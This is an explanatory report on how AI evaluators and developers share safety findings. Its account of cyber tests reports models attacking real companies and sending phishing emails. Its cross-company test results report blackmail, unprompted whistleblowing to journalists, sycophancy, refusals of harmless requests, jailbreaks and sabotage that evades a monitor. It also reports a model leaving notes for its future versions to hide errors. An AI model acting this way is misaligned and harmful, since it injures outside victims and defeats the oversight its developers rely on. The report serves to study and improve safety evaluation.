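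In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Anthropic's use of phrases such as "motivated reasoning" describes software as if it had intentions, which could mislead or alarm people. Another evaluator could avoid this problem by relying on counts, such as how often a model continued after clear evidence that its target was real.

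### Whether earlier sharing would have prevented incidents

The known break-ins in Irregular's tests took place before anyone had a finding to share. Neither Irregular nor its customers had noticed the January case, so a rule about sharing findings with other evaluators could not have prevented the break-ins in April and May unless someone had first looked at the transcripts.

If somebody had done so in January and told Irregular, the firm could have closed the connection for all its clients, and the later break-ins would probably not have happened. Several outside experts think the tests needed better monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reports that Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security welcomed Anthropic's quick disclosure but worried that nobody seemed to be watching the tests as they ran. Experts quoted by CNBC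 said that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

Sharing helped uncover the fault. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents within another day. It needed only a general hint about what to look for, not OpenAI's transcripts or a technical account of the escape, even though the two faults were different.

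Preparing evidence for an outside investigator also helped Anthropic find the January case. In August, while gathering material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found the case in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The best argument that faster sharing might have prevented harm comes from a separate test. On 25 July, Britain's AI Security Institute started a cyber evaluation and deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools. Some models went beyond the simulated network, and Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers. The institute's monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

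Anthropic had discovered on 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a similar exercise. Neither its account nor OpenAI's mentions a warning to the institute before the 28th. If Anthropic had called on the 24th, the institute might have cut the connection or watched more closely. But it might have gone ahead anyway, since OpenAI had announced three days earlier that models in a cyber test had attacked an outside company. Still, Anthropic had very little to lose by calling, because it was about to publish the same finding.

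Anthropic also took three days, including a weekend, to tell Irregular. It had already stopped its own cyber tests, but Irregular's other clients had no warning. Nobody has reported a break-in during those three days. But tests can take as little as 48 hours, so a firm like Irregular could complete a round for another client over a weekend.

### What a shared evaluator made easier

Irregular was well placed to pass the warning on because it only needed to know which models had gone through the test, not how they were related. It could also tell each client about that client's own runs without revealing anyone else's results. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of receiving Anthropic's message, and it also told Meta about Meta's incident. A developer in Anthropic's position would have struggled to do the same, because it might not have known who Irregular's other clients were.

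The finding was easy to share partly because the fault was in Irregular's own test, which the firm could describe without revealing how any developer's model worked. The usual confidentiality terms would have made a flaw in Mythos 5 harder to share. The public learned of that model's reckless behavior from Anthropic, which was free to publish it.

An evaluator may also struggle to trace a fault back through old work. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts usually cover a single engagement, and asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell a client whether that client's runs had used it. The column proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version of a program ran and with what settings. Without one, an evaluator might not know which clients to warn.

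When several developers use the same evaluator, one mistake can also affect them all. A mistake at a firm of about 45 people affected four of the world's largest AI developers. If each had used a different evaluator with its own test environment, this fault would have reached only one of them, though the others might have had different faults that nobody could compare.

Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts after an incident. This makes sense because a transcript from these tests might expose a victim's private data as well as a developer's secrets. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but said in July that it was holding back others to protect the organisations concerned. Without a prior agreement, four developers, an evaluator and several victims could easily spend weeks negotiating what to release.

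### Irregular's silence and its critics

On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular called publicly for closer cooperation across the AI industry, as PBS reported. About a week later, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected.

Irregular says that it delayed its account until its customers had spoken, out of respect for their disclosure processes, and adds that most of its findings were already public by then. Waiting can be reasonable, because a developer may need time to warn victims and establish what happened, and an evaluator that announces its clients' failures before they do may lose them as clients. Even disclosing the number of developers involved could have exposed Google, because journalists would have started looking for the fourth company.

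But the explanation does not quite fit the dates. Irregular said in a post on 14 August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its incidents until five weeks later. According to Constantin, Irregular has since said that it told the relevant developers in late July and that all four companies' break-ins were part of the same issue. Perhaps Irregular had not connected Google's case with the others when it wrote the post, or perhaps "relevant" meant only the customers that had already gone public.

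The security experts interviewed for The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* had further complaints. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that Irregular had offered three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a name after the test is written. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because repeated checks would help most with names registered later. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec was puzzled that Irregular described monitoring as an unsolved difficulty, since clients essentially pay it to watch models.

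The Record was wrong to fault Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the victims, because the post says that the affected parties were told. Woodward's wider complaint, that an outsider cannot check anything in the post, is harder to answer. Irregular could have protected its customers and still said when the faulty connection first opened, how many runs went through it and when the firm closed it. Those facts would have been the most useful to other evaluators, who could have checked their own tests for the same mistake.

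The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more forthcoming about its own incident. It published the number and nature of the events, the models involved and when it detected them. It had the advantage of being a public body that does not depend on developers for its income. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI also described the changes it had made to its tests, hoping to help others who do similar work.

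### The white paper and METR's review

Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI plans to take part. The post gave no publication date, and the paper does not appear to have come out by early November 2026.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to seal their tests from the internet, monitor them continuously and check whether each task is possible. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for highly capable AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the agencies want organisations to report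 near-misses as well as incidents to the government, and to tell the public as early as is feasible. Near-misses would include runs in which a model got online but did no harm. Reporting such runs might have revealed the fault in Irregular's test environment before anyone was hacked.

Other evaluators have begun to check their own tests. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders during its evaluations.

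METR has not yet published its independent review of the Claude incidents. It had already reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in a redacted report, and by 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November is separate from this investigation.

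## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Irregular could warn its other clients because the fault was in its own test. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, have less freedom because most of what they learn belongs to the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The agreements that followed in October and November set out what evaluators may publish. None of the terms reported so far gives an evaluator the right to share its findings with whoever is testing another company's models.

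### Editorial control

OpenAI used to restrict what outside evaluators could publish about its unreleased models. It described its rules in a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but they needed approval to publish anything from before release. OpenAI also made the final decision on which parts of their reports went into its system cards.

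The promises of September 2026 went much further. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

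METR had already worked at OpenAI twice that summer, both times with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

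METR and Redwood's other job was to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

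Reuters reports that they also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. Although redactions are visible, an evaluator at another company who reads such a report for clues can't tell where the writers held back.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but the evaluators may challenge the redactions publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

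So far only METR is in the third tier. Its embedded staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists much the same categories as examples of what Anthropic may redact, presumably in case METR's staff see such material anyway.

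Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can say what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the information itself.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's general policy is to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides know each other better. Caution is understandable with weapons research, where a careless report could be dangerous, but this policy also means that a first-tier evaluator needs the company's permission to publish findings that would embarrass it.

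### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

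| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access only to agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably OpenAI's monitoring | One training run, with the scope of the monitoring assessment still under discussion |
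| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027, and no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will write two reports. The first will cover whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards, and the second will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and its ability to detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

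OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security risk, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Here too, OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad. Apollo will find it hard to check that promise, because a training method can be both a trade secret and the cause of a flaw.

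The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Follow-up questions about confidential information must also go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

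Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember an experiment or know only part of what happened, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether many of the most useful leads become public.

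Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they hear informally. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants employee-level access and considers it essential to be able to describe the limits publicly.

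Employees may be reluctant to talk even with permission. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says working with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its safety work.

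### Working for both companies

The developers worry that evaluators on their premises could take secrets to a rival. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters in October that, as precautions, company employees could watch embedded teams work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time.

The second precaution could apply to individuals, in which case METR would need two separate teams, or to whole organisations, in which case METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI about a month after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. A ban on whole organisations was therefore apparently dropped during the talks, at least for METR, though a ban on individuals may have been kept.

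As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public rule on whether one person may work on both of METR's teams, how long someone would have to wait before moving from one to the other, or what Apollo's six staff may do when their four months at OpenAI end. METR does not let its Anthropic team share its work with other colleagues, but a person who changes teams would still remember that work.

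Evaluators have been testing competing companies' models for years without such a bar. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has two entries dated 5 February 2026 in its list of assessments, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the Claude model. METR has done much the same job inside both companies. In March, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In the summer, it worked with Redwood at OpenAI. Anyone who had done the Anthropic work would have known some good places to start at OpenAI.

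One organisation can also hold several developers' confidential information and keep it separate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant. Each participant then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. METR could compare the companies, but each company learned only what the others had cleared for release.

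According to UA.News, Anthropic compares METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Those inspectors work for a regulator that supervises competing banks and can compare its findings across them. If developers barred an evaluation organisation from working for two of them, it could not make such comparisons. It would also depend more on its one client, and so have less power to object to a redaction.

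### Trade secrets and the evaluators' conditions

The developers have more to lose from a leak than they did when outsiders only sent questions to a finished model. In an announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offers evaluators source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Any of these could save a competitor months of work, and technology companies routinely forbid outside firms to share such information. A leak would also come at a particularly bad time, because the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of what could be major stock listings.

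Attackers could also steal secrets from a loyal evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds two developers' secrets is a more attractive target than one that holds only one developer's.

Goodfire gives rivals a different reason to worry because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training and improve its models. They could pass useful techniques to their next client just by doing their job well. METR and Apollo mostly look for failures, and learning about a failure helps a rival less than learning how to build a better model. A ban aimed at people who help with training would protect much of what developers fear losing and still let safety evaluators work for more than one company.

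The prospect of a stock listing also gives a developer a reason to withhold bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI both say redaction protects confidential information, but the information they most want to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a risk. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

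In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

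Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator seems to conflict with that last condition. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. An evaluator like this might hesitate to pass a finding to a competitor's evaluator, even if its contract allowed it, because its parent company has other income from Anthropic to protect.

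METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. According to Reuters, it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Private interviews are hard to reconcile with having company employees watch evaluators at work, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a colleague's mistake with another employee watching.

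According to press descriptions, neither the letter nor METR's proposal includes a request for permission to warn the people testing a competitor's models. Evaluators may have left it out because asking for it in October would have confirmed what the developers feared. They may also expect those testers to learn of the findings through publication.

### A flaw at one company, suspected at the other

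Suppose a METR researcher at Anthropic discovers that models are learning to hide failed tests. She traces this to a stage of training in which the reward depends only on the model's final report. She suspects OpenAI rewards its models in a similar way. Claude and GPT models share no known weights, so the training method is her only reason to expect the same problem at OpenAI. Meanwhile, other METR staff are preparing to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

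The researcher can report the finding to Anthropic immediately, and Anthropic can then correct its own training. Anthropic may also tell OpenAI, because the confidential information is its own, but none of the reported terms requires it to.

A METR evaluator working inside Anthropic who suspects a danger at OpenAI cannot simply tell her METR colleagues there, because her team is not allowed to share its work outside the team. METR and Anthropic could agree on an exception for suspected dangers at other developers, but the reported terms don't include one.

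METR can publish the finding without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic might redact the description of the reward. Press reports do not list training methods among the redaction categories, but they give only examples, and Anthropic has elsewhere described training information as commercially sensitive. If Anthropic redacted the description, METR could still report that it had found a flaw in training, explain what kind of information was missing and object to its removal. METR's colleagues at OpenAI would read this along with everyone else. They would not know the exact cause, but they would have good reason to check how OpenAI rewards its models.

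They might have to wait for it, however. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. It can work faster. Its November assessment of Anthropic covered research in October. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which give developers time to fix problems before publication. The delay protects users when a finding explains how to attack a model, but a rival could finish an entire training run with the same flaw in the meantime.

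The researcher might also transfer to METR's OpenAI team. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, so she could test the rewards for final reports first without telling anyone why. OpenAI would see what she was testing and might guess why, but she would not have handed over a document or repeated a confidential fact. Her contract with Anthropic could forbid her to use what she had learned there, but that would be hard to enforce because a competent evaluator might start with those rewards even without that knowledge.

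A ban on working at both companies, or a long enough wait between them, would stop a researcher from taking knowledge of Anthropic's training methods to OpenAI, but it would also stop her from finding the flaw there. A narrower rule could let her suggest a question for the OpenAI team, such as whether models conceal failed tests, after someone at METR with no role in either assessment had checked that the question revealed nothing about Anthropic's methods.

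The finding would be harder to share in the other direction, from Apollo's team at OpenAI to METR's team at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer told Apollo about the same flaw, having noticed it in an earlier training run. Apollo could not verify this independently, because its access covers only the agreed models and periods, which exclude that run. It would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. METR would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

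If Apollo found the flaw in training data that it was allowed to examine, it could publish the conclusion in its report on training, but OpenAI could remove the supporting evidence if it was confidential. METR's team at Anthropic would then know what to look for but not how strong Apollo's evidence was. Transluce could not publish the finding if it concerned a model that OpenAI used only internally. Goodfire would report the finding mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

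OpenAI has already published a similar finding about one of its own models. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, UA.News reports. Because the finding is public, evaluators at Anthropic can search for such notes in Claude's training records without anyone breaking a contract.

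## Voluntary exchange among AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers

Developers may share findings about their own models, even when the evaluators embedded with them may not. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, and members of an industry body agreed to warn one another privately about certain dangers. Government institutes have tested models together and are developing common methods. Outside researchers sometimes find the same flaw in several companies' models, and have created a single form for reporting it. Participation in all of these exchanges is voluntary, and an evaluator with a confidential finding can make very little use of them.

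### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported how its own models did. To avoid major misunderstandings about how each other's models worked, the companies shared their results with each other before publishing separate reports on 27 August.

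Both companies switched off some of the external filters that normally block dangerous requests or answers. Evaluators often ask for this because a filter can hide what the model itself would have done. But the results therefore do not show what ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude would have encountered.

For its largest test, Anthropic used a version of Claude that does not refuse requests. It played the user in conversations based on 250 short scenarios, and Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without knowing which model it was judging. OpenAI's tests included attempts to trick a model into revealing a password from its hidden instructions. The main results were as follows:

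| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, bombs or attacks. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious still |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to encouraging a user's delusions |
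| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did this in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Keeping a hidden password secret | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more answers |
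| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in every model but judged none severely misaligned. In one simulated case, a wealth manager asked GPT-4.1 how to invest the savings of a cautious 68-year-old widow. GPT-4.1 recommended a portfolio with 55% in shares and cryptocurrency, which it calculated would roughly triple the firm's fees.

In some of the tests, Anthropic looked for faults it already knew about in Claude. It had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's weaknesses, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved just as badly in them. After Anthropic adapted the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had also reported that Claude Opus 4 occasionally exposed wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. All of OpenAI's models did this too. In one scenario,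 GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists after the company's directors tried to restore priority to luxury hotels.

The OpenAI and Claude models share no known weights, so these results fit the leaderboard evidence that strong models from different developers have many of the same faults. The results also suggest that a description of a fault can help evaluators of unrelated models, at least when the fault concerns how models behave under pressure.

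Attacks designed for one company's models are a weaker test of another's. OpenAI's testers had earlier found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude word for word. Claude did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this, because the attacks targeted its own models and Claude might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. An evaluator whose model withstands another evaluator's attacks should still try to find new ones.

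### Problems with borrowed tests

The companies also found that a test built for one model can give misleading results on another. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, and the software made OpenAI's models write their commands to other programs as plain text instead of using the mechanism OpenAI provides for this. GPT-4o and o3 made obvious mistakes with these commands in about 6% of all transcripts. The software also discarded the reasoning models' private notes between turns, and Anthropic left out o3-pro because the software did not work with it.

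The distortion was greatest in a test of sabotage, in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributes most of the gap to how well each model could work with its software. An evaluator who received only the scores might have concluded that Claude was unusually good at deceiving its overseers.

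In one set of jailbreak attempts, errors by OpenAI's automated grader made the Claude models appear to do worse than o3. After OpenAI allowed for those errors, the models performed about equally. Both companies warned against treating their results as exact comparisons. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not use tests that depend on reading it. That reasoning could be the most important evidence for a finding about concealment.

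The exercise probably changed the companies' tests more than their models. Anthropic says it learned about limitations in Claude and improved its testing tools. OpenAI says Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as whistleblowing, helped it check behaviour outside its normal tests. Both companies reported progress on misuse and sycophancy in newer models, but those models came out within weeks of the tests, and OpenAI credits part of GPT-5's improvement to a new training method.

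OpenAI and Anthropic differed over how much effort the tests had taken. OpenAI found them fairly easy to run and thought standard software would make future rounds easier still. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination "demands substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing tests would help more people, and Anthropic has released its sabotage and blackmail tests for others to use. Developers who publish their tests don't have to negotiate with each rival, but the tests may end up in later models' training data.

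OpenAI and Anthropic published their safety evaluations of each other's models together despite their commercial rivalry. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The exercise covered only models already on sale, so neither company had to show a competitor what it was about to release. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped to arrange it, which suggests that an outside evaluator can be useful as a go-between even when the developers do the testing.

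### Private warnings between developers

Developers also share some unpublished findings. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

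The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Members can also warn one another about threats, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate models, and about "capabilities of concern". According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, these capabilities include those related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to computer attacks and to acting without human control.

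It is less clear whether a developer would use the agreement to report that its model conceals mistakes when it writes code. The first category includes weaknesses that "may compromise the safety, security, or intended functionality" of a model, and hidden mistakes would seem to qualify. But the forum's examples in that category are all ways to attack a model or get past its safeguards, so a developer that didn't want to report the problem could argue that no attack was involved. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also describes the sharing as voluntary, so the developer wouldn't need a reason to withhold the finding.

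The forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. A rival can use these straight away, and sharing them reveals little about how the sender trains its models. But because the exchange is private, outsiders have to rely on the forum's own account of how well it works. They cannot judge how quickly warnings reach other members or whether any recipient went on to find the same flaw.

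The agreement is between the Frontier Model Forum's member firms, all of them developers, and does not include outside evaluators. The forum's founding mandate in 2023 was broader and included sharing with governments and other interested groups. In a May 2026 brief, the forum says that a developer may choose to tell a government agency about a new threat or early results from its own testing, and it calls for clearer rules and protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). For now, outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo would hear of a developer's warning only if a member chose to tell them.

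Some makers of related models are also outside the agreement. Meta could use it to warn the other five members about a flaw in Llama's weights, but DeepSeek, which has built a model on those weights, is not a member, and neither are the many smaller companies and university groups that fine-tune Llama. The other five members mostly train their own models from scratch, so they probably need the warning less than the groups left out.

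Biology is the area where the forum has come closest to involving outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) mentions a preliminary scheme that sorts information from biological safety tests into what the public may see, what only trusted expert networks may see, and what should stay private. These categories resemble the three audiences that Canada's ISED distinguishes, but ISED advises evaluators on what to tell others, while the forum's scheme reflects what its member companies think they should release.

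### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes can share findings more easily when they test the same model together with the developer's consent. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing lets evaluators compare notes on a flaw while there is still time to look for it again. But a joint test of Claude does not by itself give either institute permission to describe a flaw in Claude to OpenAI.

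The two institutes also belong to an international network that governments set up in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. For its first joint exercise, the network chose Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so the participants did not need access to a secret model. In later exercises, they tested models in different languages and also tested AI agents.

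Such exercises are partly meant to show whether different evaluators can get the same result from the same test. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, and that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They also want evaluators to state how uncertain their results are and to check them for errors, for example by reading transcripts.

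Evaluators need more than a test's questions to repeat it. ISED recommends recording the exact version of the model, any instructions it received and its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. If another model does the grading, evaluators should also record that model's version and instructions and have people check some of its decisions. Unsuitable software and grading errors both affected Anthropic and OpenAI's results, which supports this advice.

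Two careful evaluators can also get different results because they are measuring different things. One may test the most a model can do with the best available prompts and tools, while the other tests how it performs in ordinary use. The network considers both approaches legitimate as long as evaluators say which one they chose. If A found a dangerous ability after weeks of improving its prompts, and B ran the same questions once with the standard settings and didn't find it, B's result would not contradict A's.

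The network has not settled which information evaluators should share. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members and people from industry discussed the conflict between being open about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce dangerous abilities, but did not resolve it. They thought templates could help, but did not agree on how flexible a standard report should be.

ISED has since offered one member's answer, which lists the network's members among the government institutes that could receive the methods behind successful jailbreaks. ISED would share tests that contain instructions for weapons only with vetted people who need them. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless sample questions. ISED also suggests that the network's members could hold test questions that developers should not see.

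If members followed this advice, an institute that found a jailbreak in one model could alert the other institutes before they tested a related model. But ISED's post is guidance and does not override a contract with a developer. China also does not belong to the network, so the members have no partner institute in the country where DeepSeek and Alibaba train their models.

The network worked mainly on methods in 2026. It has dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator for the year, and UK AISI planned to lead work on more detailed guidance. The network already has a guide to automated evaluations, and members in Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union have written a series of posts on good practice. Common methods would make it easier for B to use A's finding,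 but A would still need permission to send it.

### One report for several developers

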